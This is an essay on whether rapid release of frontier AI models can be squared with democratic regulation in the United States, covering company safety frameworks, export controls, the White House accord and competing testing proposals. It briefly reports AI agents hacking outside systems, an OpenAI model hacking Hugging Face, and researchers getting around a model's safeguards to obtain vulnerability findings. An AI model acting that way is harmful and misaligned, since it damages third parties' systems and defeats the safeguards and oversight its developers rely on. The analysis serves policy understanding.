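# Can fast, safe deployment of powerful AI be reconciled with democratic decisions about its regulation?

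## How AI models are released and how the United States makes law about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It learns from very large amounts of text and other data and can write software, analyse documents, carry out research tasks and hold a conversation. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models and bring out new ones every few months. In the United States, the company that builds a frontier model also decides on its release (making it available to people outside the company), and no federal statute requires the company to ask permission first.

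A powerful model can endanger people who never chose to use it, and in a democracy decisions about such risks usually fall to elected lawmakers or to agencies that answer to them. But lawmaking is slow, and developers may release several newer models before a bill about the current one becomes law. This conflict would remain even if every model were reliable and well controlled, because people can disagree about how much risk and change they want to accept.

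### One model, from training to release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model is a convenient example because Anthropic published more than 300 pages about it and the federal government intervened three days after the release.

The company alone makes the first decision, which is when to start training. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, delayed pretraining of its next model (the long first phase, in which a model learns from bulk data) by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted time to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions) and said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

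Anthropic trained Fable 5 on data from the public web, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model. Further training then shaped the model into an assistant. Engineers saved snapshots during training, and testers tried early snapshots as well as the final version.

Before releasing the model, Anthropic deployed it internally, and its staff used it extensively. This was partly a test, and it led Anthropic to conclude that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers. But internal use carries its own risks, and outsiders know little about how companies decide on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who suspect that companies largely lack internal governance for this step. A developer's published rules for testing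 its models and deciding whether to proceed are usually called a safety framework. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than earlier models did. Staff may therefore have used such a model for weeks before the public learns of the risk.

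Evaluators then check whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a well-funded team developing novel biological or chemical weapons could use the model in place of the few world-class experts it would otherwise have to recruit. As a harmless proxy, Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the other three pairs beat all the pairs that included one of them. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic still judged, on all its evidence, that the model fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous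 models". Outside testers, including the research organisation METR and the UK AI Security Institute, also examined the model. Their findings inform the company's decision, but the testers cannot veto it.

Under the version of the policy in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with power to elect directors. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the company relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, the claim that its models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory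 Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

The companies also write the rules they apply. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A May 26 revision changed the threshold for novel weapons two weeks before Fable 5's release. Anthropic said this was to track the threat more closely, and that may well be right. But the two officers who decide on deployment also propose changes to the thresholds, and only the company's board has to agree.

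Anthropic released the model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners. Anthropic said at the launch that it had set the classifiers to err on the side of caution so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". On average, they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

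### From a bill to a rule that someone can enforce

A federal statute begins as a bill that a member introduces in the House of Representatives or the Senate. The bill goes to one or more committees, whose chairs largely decide whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills end there without a vote. A bill that a committee approves can go to the floor. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but Senate rules let senators prolong debate until 60 of the 100 vote to end it, so 41 senators can stop most legislation. Certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote threshold, but Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, and a testing requirement for AI models would probably be excluded.

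Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A bill that has not finished this process when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

After the president signs a bill, an agency often still has to write the detailed rules, because Congress tends to set general duties and delegate the rest. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule with its reasons. White House officials review the more important rules before publication. Congress can cancel a new rule by joint resolution, but the president can veto that resolution.

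A company harmed by a rule can then sue, and judges can suspend the rule while the case runs. They strike down rules that go beyond the statute or that the agency has failed to justify. In recent years the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to defend their rules. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading. Both rulings would make it hard for an agency to license frontier models under an old, general statute.

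News coverage often uses "regulation" for any official move on AI, which hides large differences in who acts and who can compel whom.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or a state legislature and governor | Agencies, prosecutors and private parties, through the courts | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act |
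| Agency rule | An agency, within the limits of a statute | The agency, subject to court review | Commerce Department export regulations |
| Executive order | The president alone | The president, over federal agencies; over companies only where a statute already supplies the power | The order of June 2, 2026 on advanced AI |
| Voluntary commitment | The company | Nobody directly | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

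The line between binding rules and voluntary commitments is somewhat blurred. A later president can revoke an executive order with a signature. A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment, but the Federal Trade Commission can pursue it if its broken promises deceive consumers. State and foreign statutes can also make parts of a company's practice mandatory. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to show how its practices align with the California act and European Union rules.

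Government can also act very fast when an existing statute applies. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Congress had passed the underlying statute in 2018 and exempted such controls from most of the procedure described above. Models like Fable 5 did not exist until years later, and Congress did not vote on whether the public should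 bear the risks of this one.

### Safe, acceptable, legitimate

Arguments about the June order tended to run together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

Whether a system is safe is a factual question about what harm it could cause and how likely that harm is with the safeguards in place. The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the finding, replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. More testing by people with less at stake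 can narrow such a dispute.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a value judgment that testing cannot settle. Anthropic described its new model's catastrophic risk from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty", and released the model. Two people who accept that estimate could still disagree about the release. One might think the risk too high for any commercial product, while the other might put more weight on new medicines and better-defended computer networks. Anthropic makes this judgment openly, since its policy commits it to explaining why it believes the benefits justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, notes that the company could report an unacceptably high level of risk across the industry and still proceed.

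Legitimacy concerns who has the authority to make that judgment for everyone else. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not individual companies. Developers of frontier models mostly set their own limits. A critic could agree with Anthropic's estimate of the risk and the balance it struck, and still object that nobody had authorized the company to make that decision. An elected government can have the authority to decide and still misread the evidence. Anthropic's complaint in June was partly that the government had done so and partly about procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical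 facts, which in its view this order lacked.

Technical findings about safety are not fully separate from values, because how much evidence people want before they call a system safe depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Law tends to change more slowly than technology, which writers on technology policy call the "pacing problem." The business writer Larry Downes's well-known version, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), is that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay of June 2026, illustrates the problem with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Recent release dates support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated June 30, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude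 Opus 5 is dated July 24. Neither model surpassed Fable 5 overall, but a legislator who began studying Fable 5 at its launch would have had two more models to consider within 45 days.

A faster legislature would solve only part of the problem. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society can easily change its course but doesn't yet know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma means that lawmakers may have to choose between regulating in ignorance and waiting until it may be too late to do much.

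Lawmakers regulating frontier AI face both limited knowledge of its risks and growing dependence on it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, and a congressional committee trying to write those tests into a statute would hardly know more. Three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic was protesting against the recall of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though it turned the model off that same evening. Withdrawing a model stays technically easy while it runs only on servers that the developer or its partners control, but doing so disrupts customers more as they come to depend on it. If a developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, copies spread and no order can recall them.

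Collingridge's remedy was disciplined trial and error, with small steps, flexible designs and mistakes that do little harm. Anthropic did something like this when it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in April 2026, then released a model of that class to the public in June. Two months was enough for the company to build new safeguards, but it is very little time for a public body to learn what it would need to know.

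### What "compatible" means

Fast release counts here as compatible with democratic decision-making if a public decision comes early enough to change the outcome, is based on adequate information and binds the developer. A public decision is one that an elected legislature makes, or that another body makes within limits the legislature has set.

None of this requires Congress to vote on each model. Legislators could decide years in advance what level of risk is tolerable, or who should judge it, and let others apply that decision. The right time to decide also depends on what the public wants to control. A decision made before release is early enough to protect consumers, but it may be too late if the public is worried about internal deployment. Adequate information means that the public body knows roughly what the company knows, including about systems that only employees have used, and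 a decision is binding only if the developer cannot decline it.

The June order meets this standard only in part. It bound Anthropic and kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks, but it came after release, and Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Voluntary testing before release can do much better on timing and information, but it leaves the company free to release the model anyway.

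Proposals for dealing with the conflict differ mainly in how much control they would take from developers. Some people would leave release decisions to the companies, with voluntary promises such as the White House accord that six of them signed on September 29, 2026. Others want the government to test every frontier model before release, and some of them, including Amodei, also want it to have the power to block releases, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June. Members of Congress have also introduced frontier AI bills. Still others want developers to slow down or stop until the public has decided what it is willing to accept.

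## The case for leaving release decisions to the companies

Developers already decide when to release their models, so people who want to leave that decision with them are mostly defending existing practice. In September 2026 this group included two leading Republicans, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The next day Johnson said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and added that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both statements.

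Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, had a more demanding version. He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out rules for regulating itself and what it would need to make companies face a consequence for breaking them. Congress could then codify some of the industry's rules, whereas Johnson's version would leave the decision with the companies indefinitely.

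### Knowledge, timing and existing law

The companies know more about their models than anyone in government does, since they train them, test them and use them internally before release. Trump made a similar point on September 29, when he told reporters that the models are "very complex" and very hard for an outsider to get into, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The government's limited resources support his point. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration has given it. Its operating budget is $15 million. Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. But Frazier was criticizing the government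 for failing to recruit them, and since hiring could narrow the gap in expertise, that gap is a weak reason to leave release decisions with the companies permanently.

Rules written early may also lock in the wrong approach. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that his big concern was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the outcome people were trying to avoid. He also said that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the people have an impulse and the government responds to it. Johnson gave an example from the House, where an AI task force published principles and proposals for legislation in December 2024 that he considered obsolete by September 2026. The task force's two leaders, Republican Jay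 Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, seem to have drawn a different lesson, since both are now sponsoring frontier AI bills.

Supporters of self-regulation accept that the law should apply to AI, but many of them would regulate what people do with models rather than the models themselves. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this approach as one that lets developers experiment without licences or detailed technical standards, though Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves would regulate the large developers as organizations. Much existing law already regulates what people do, whatever technology they use. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and consumer law forbids deceptive claims about any product. People can also sue, and a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Duball reported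 that lawyers filed a class action against OpenAI under California's computer fraud statute after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

It is unclear how strong a reason this is. Anthropic told the same investors that it did not know which laws would apply to harms from chatbots, and a court may need years to decide. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and the worst accidents that developers describe would cost far more than any company could pay.

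### What delay costs

While a useful model waits for approval, people go without its benefits. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that government review before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. Nobody has good figures for the benefits that would be lost to such a delay in AI. The classic attempt to measure such losses for another technology concerns medicines.

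Before 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to block a new drug whose manufacturer had not shown that it was safe. Amendments passed that year removed the time limit, required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and put clinical trials under the agency's supervision. The economist Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether these changes left patients better off.

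He started from a striking fall in the number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of this the law had caused, Peltzman built a model of the market without it. He assumed that companies want to have a certain number of drug formulas available, *N\**, which depends on recent prescription sales and on spending on doctors. Each year they close a fixed share *k* of the gap between that number and the number already developed, *N*. The number of new drugs in year *t* is then

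*n*(*t*) = *k* × [*N\**(*t*) − *N*(*t* − 1)]

Data for 1948–62 gave a *k* of about two thirds, and the model closely matched the ups and downs of those years. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth, using consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value a product above its price. Consumers lost $300–400 million a year, plus about $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition. The amendments also saved people money they would have spent on drugs that didn't work. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribe, he put that saving at $100–150 million a year, and he thought the true figure was less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on everything Americans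 spent on drugs.

The FDA and its Senate allies rejected these findings at hearings in 1973, according to Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. FDA officials said, correctly, that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model already allowed for that. They also said that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the agency's list of these drugs was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version did show a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged him to name one significant drug that British patients had and Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned two heart drugs but would not defend a list.

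William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared drug approvals in the United States and Britain over a decade and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their stricter system. In 1974 the director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs conceded that some drugs available only abroad offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience, and that any lag was an inevitable result of the legal standards, but he still opposed repealing those standards.

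So delay did harm patients, and Seidman also explains why politicians tend to neglect that harm. People harmed by a bad drug can testify before Congress, but nobody can identify the patients an unapproved drug would have saved. The FDA's commissioner complained in 1974 that he could not find a single congressional hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug. Officials deciding whether to allow the release of frontier models could face the same one-sided pressure.

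Peltzman's evidence supports self-regulation less than its advocates might hope. He compared a strict system of government approval with a lighter one. The FDA could block unsafe drugs under both, and it kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market under the lighter, pre-1962 system. His article also left out the 1962 amendments' effects on safety. In separate work he suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting more disasters like thalidomide in return for faster medical progress, but Seidman calls that part of the analysis highly speculative. And a patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, whereas a frontier model could harm people who never use it.

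The more recent study *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Regulators still made that decision, but much faster. This suggests that the length of a review and the cost of passing it matter more than whether a review exists, and a 30-day wait for an AI model is much shorter than years of clinical trials. Supporters of self-regulation can reply that requirements grow. One drug company submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for another in 1968.

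### What the White House and the companies have agreed

The administration's own policy grew up in stages between June and December 2026, and it combines self-regulation with a good deal of government involvement.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI on May 21 but rejected the text hours beforehand. He told reporters he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China and everyone else, Fortune (2026) reported. The draft would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the order he signed on June 2 allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

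Under the order, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Public release usually comes after that, so the total wait can be longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Because the definition depends on hacking ability, a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would apparently not be covered.

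*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that White House officials went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. The officials did not publish it.

**The September accord.** On September 29, after a summer in which AI agents had hacked outside systems, Trump and six companies signed a one-page agreement on how the companies should supervise their own models. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They made four commitments:

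- to adopt internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from getting into technical systems in unintended ways;
- to give internal oversight staff enough power to do their job;
- to have independent auditors assess whether models work as their designers intended;
- to have an independent committee of the board review the company's compliance.

Trump called the voluntary safety pact "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The pact mentions future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

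On the same day, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term explains the name of the body that came next.

Trump had said at the signing that he might set up a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. In early October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The president can dismiss these officials, except for Vance, who is elected, so the Force is quite different from an independent regulator.

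The accord set no deadlines. The Force agreed some with the six companies, and the White House published them on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
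| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor hired in December could still be at work when the company releases its next model.

### Is the review voluntary?

On paper, the testing program is voluntary. The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines, and under its terms the program does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted by the law firm Jenner & Block in *New AI Executive Order*).

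The following weeks made this harder to believe. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this was "at the request of the US government" and called it bad news. By July 8 the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to a news report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

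People with very different politics have described this as licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Ball largely agreed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Neither is neutral, since the Center is a persistent critic of Trump and Ball, as SmarterX noted, was about to join OpenAI when he wrote. But the free-market James Madison Institute has a related worry, that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what models may output.

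Altman was more positive after OpenAI's broad launch and called the process "very productive". Tyler Saltsman, who runs the security company EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that voluntary review lets the government learn about new capabilities and set basic expectations "without slowing down innovation".

It seems that the leading developers could not comfortably refuse the government's request for review in June and July. OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department impose export controls on Anthropic, a competitor, and the federal government is also a large customer. Still, OpenAI waited less than two weeks, and two episodes in one month provide little evidence about how the August framework works. The arrangement may even be worse than licensing, since a licensing law would normally include published criteria and a way to appeal. One person familiar with the Anthropic dispute told Axios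 that an agreed scale for the severity of safeguard failures might have prevented the export controls.

### Who can change the terms

The accord has no penalties. Trump describes it as "morally binding", and a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps his displeasure. How much this matters depends on whether companies would act on safety concerns anyway, and the argument that they know more than outsiders doesn't show that they would. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI knew about the danger, but those with the power to act on it had other priorities. An outside reviewer would have known less but would have had no product to launch. External auditors could supply some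 of that independence, though the companies choose and pay them.

Government involvement under the June order has a stronger democratic basis than leaving release decisions to the companies, because voters elected the president who directs it and can hold his party responsible for the results. But Congress set none of the terms. Trump cut the review period from 90 days to 30 without a vote, and he or a successor could lengthen it or drop it in the same way. Voters also can't judge the framework, because they are not allowed to read it. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It does not show that either has happened, but the possibility still deserves attention because the industry is close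 to the president. The Straits Times reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation did not prevent OpenAI's June launch from being restricted.

Defenders reply that the arrangement is meant to be fast and flexible. The administration had a testing framework about two months after the June order, and it turned the accord into dated commitments in 65 days. In mid-September, by contrast, no AI safety bill in Congress had nearly enough support to pass. New capabilities "emerge faster than agencies can promulgate rules", according to *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) by BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation programs for other industries and does not support the White House's approach uncritically. An informal arrangement is also easier to correct. If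 30 days proves too long or too short, the president can change it in an afternoon, whereas the 1962 drug amendments remained in force despite Peltzman's criticism and the FDA's own admission that they caused delays.

This is a good argument for acting informally while Congress is still deciding, but a much weaker one against Congress ever acting, because a president can remove a useful safeguard just as quickly as a useless one. Tillis's version largely avoids this problem, since companies would try out rules and lawmakers would then make the successful ones binding. But Congress would have to be willing to pass a law and the president to sign it, and Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation after the accord.

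## The case for government testing, with or without a power to block

A company that signed the White House accord can still release a model that its own auditor considers dangerous. Supporters of mandatory testing want Congress to require developers to submit frontier models to a government body, or a private one that the government recognizes, for examination before releasing them to the public.

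People who agree on that much disagree about what should happen after a bad result. Some see testing mainly as a source of information. The stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Senate, was to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to oversee AI. Others want the official who receives the results to be able to block a release. A third group favours licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until a public body approves it. A power to block and licensing differ most when officials do nothing, because the developer can then release the model unless the law requires a licence. The 1962 drug amendments moved American drug law from a power to block to licensing.

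### OpenAI's plan for tests without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the order that set up voluntary review. The proposal starts from the principle that representative government should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI and how fast the technology advances. Few critics of the industry would dispute that, but the powers the proposal would give government are more modest than the principle suggests.

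Congress would first make CAISI permanent, with a secure budget, faster hiring at competitive pay and access to classified computers. Testing would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and only for the most capable models. CAISI would then examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product as customers would use it. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to deploy, because CAISI's role would not be "to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings along with its own response.

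CAISI would also have a statutory deadline. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI proposes that private organizations certified by CAISI periodically assess models already in internal use. These organizations would also assess security and progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors). Large developers would hire an auditor every year, report serious incidents, and remain liable for severe harms.

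There is a reasonable case for not giving CAISI a veto. It is still small, and a regulator that can't yet tell a dangerous model from a harmless one could do a lot of damage by blocking releases. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new responsibilities gradually, and it prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Even without a veto, CAISI could put some pressure on companies by publishing its advice, because a company that released a model against that advice would give useful evidence to anyone who later sued it.

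The National Transportation Safety Board is a partial precedent. It investigates crashes and can only recommend changes, yet regulators and manufacturers adopt most of its recommendations. But its advice about aircraft often goes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can make it compulsory. Under OpenAI's plan, no agency would have that power over CAISI's advice. To overrule a developer, the government would need a new statute or would have to use some other power, as it did with export controls in June.

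OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once favoured a stronger system. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences.

The most detailed criticism of the blueprint is about whether it would work at all. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), an annotated copy of the blueprint that the think tank Institute for Security and Technology published about two weeks later, goes through each provision and asks what Congress would have to build. Its central point is that the compulsory test binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to run it. A missed deadline has the same effect as a pass, so models would get through whenever an understaffed CAISI failed to finish testing them in time. Anthropic alone released three models in 45 days in the summer of 2026, although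 OpenAI's plan would exempt versions that differ little from a model CAISI has already tested. A future Congress could also severely weaken the system by cutting CAISI's budget, without voting to end the tests.

Khan also found that the blueprint leaves some of its main terms undefined, including "severe risk", which appears in its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability. Such gaps can last for years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

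Measurement is harder still, because nobody has an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies it will be measuring. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. That may be slightly too strict, because a company could report rough indicators in the meantime, such as the share of its research done by AI. But it would be difficult to show from these that a company had broken the law.

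The blueprint's transparency rules have a more ordinary weakness that Congress could fix quickly. A developer would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact to protect security or trade secrets. The yearly auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether it had redacted too much. Khan suggests that companies file a complete, confidential version with a regulator. Khan also warns that if Congress replaced state laws on the same risks with federal law, as OpenAI wants, before CAISI's tests were ready, there would be a period with no working rules.

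In December 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman returned to the subject in a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a call for standards to keep people in control. The June blueprint had already given CAISI the job of writing standards, so calling for them is not in itself a change in OpenAI's position. It would be a change for OpenAI to accept that someone outside the company could stop a model that failed to meet them.

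### Anthropic, aviation and the leaked bill

Anthropic made a stronger proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, eight days after OpenAI's and two days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. The framework came out alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Khan, Anthropic wanted a testing regime like the FAA's, in which the government can block a deployment that fails its tests or reverse one already made.

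In the United States, airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design. The agency and the manufacturer first settle which requirements apply. The manufacturer then runs tests and analyses to show that the aircraft meets them. FAA engineers check the results, or the agency delegates that work to company employees. The FAA can also ground an aircraft it has already certified. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the agency grounded the aircraft and did not let it fly again for 20 months.

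The aviation analogy fits the legal power Anthropic had in mind, but it is a weaker guide to how testing would go. Aviation regulators have a numerical target for catastrophic failures, and engineers can estimate from long experience how often a part will break. Testers of frontier models have no comparable target and very little experience of serious accidents. Certifying a new airliner also takes years, so an AI regulator would have to work many times faster than the FAA, with much worse information.

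By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists the conditions under which the government could block a model's release or use. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The figures follow those in California's AI laws.

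If Congress had adopted this trigger, it would have decided for itself how much harm is too much, which OpenAI's blueprint does not call for. But the draft gives no figure for how likely the harm must be, so one judge could decide that a 2% chance of an epidemic was foreseeable but not imminent, and another could disagree.

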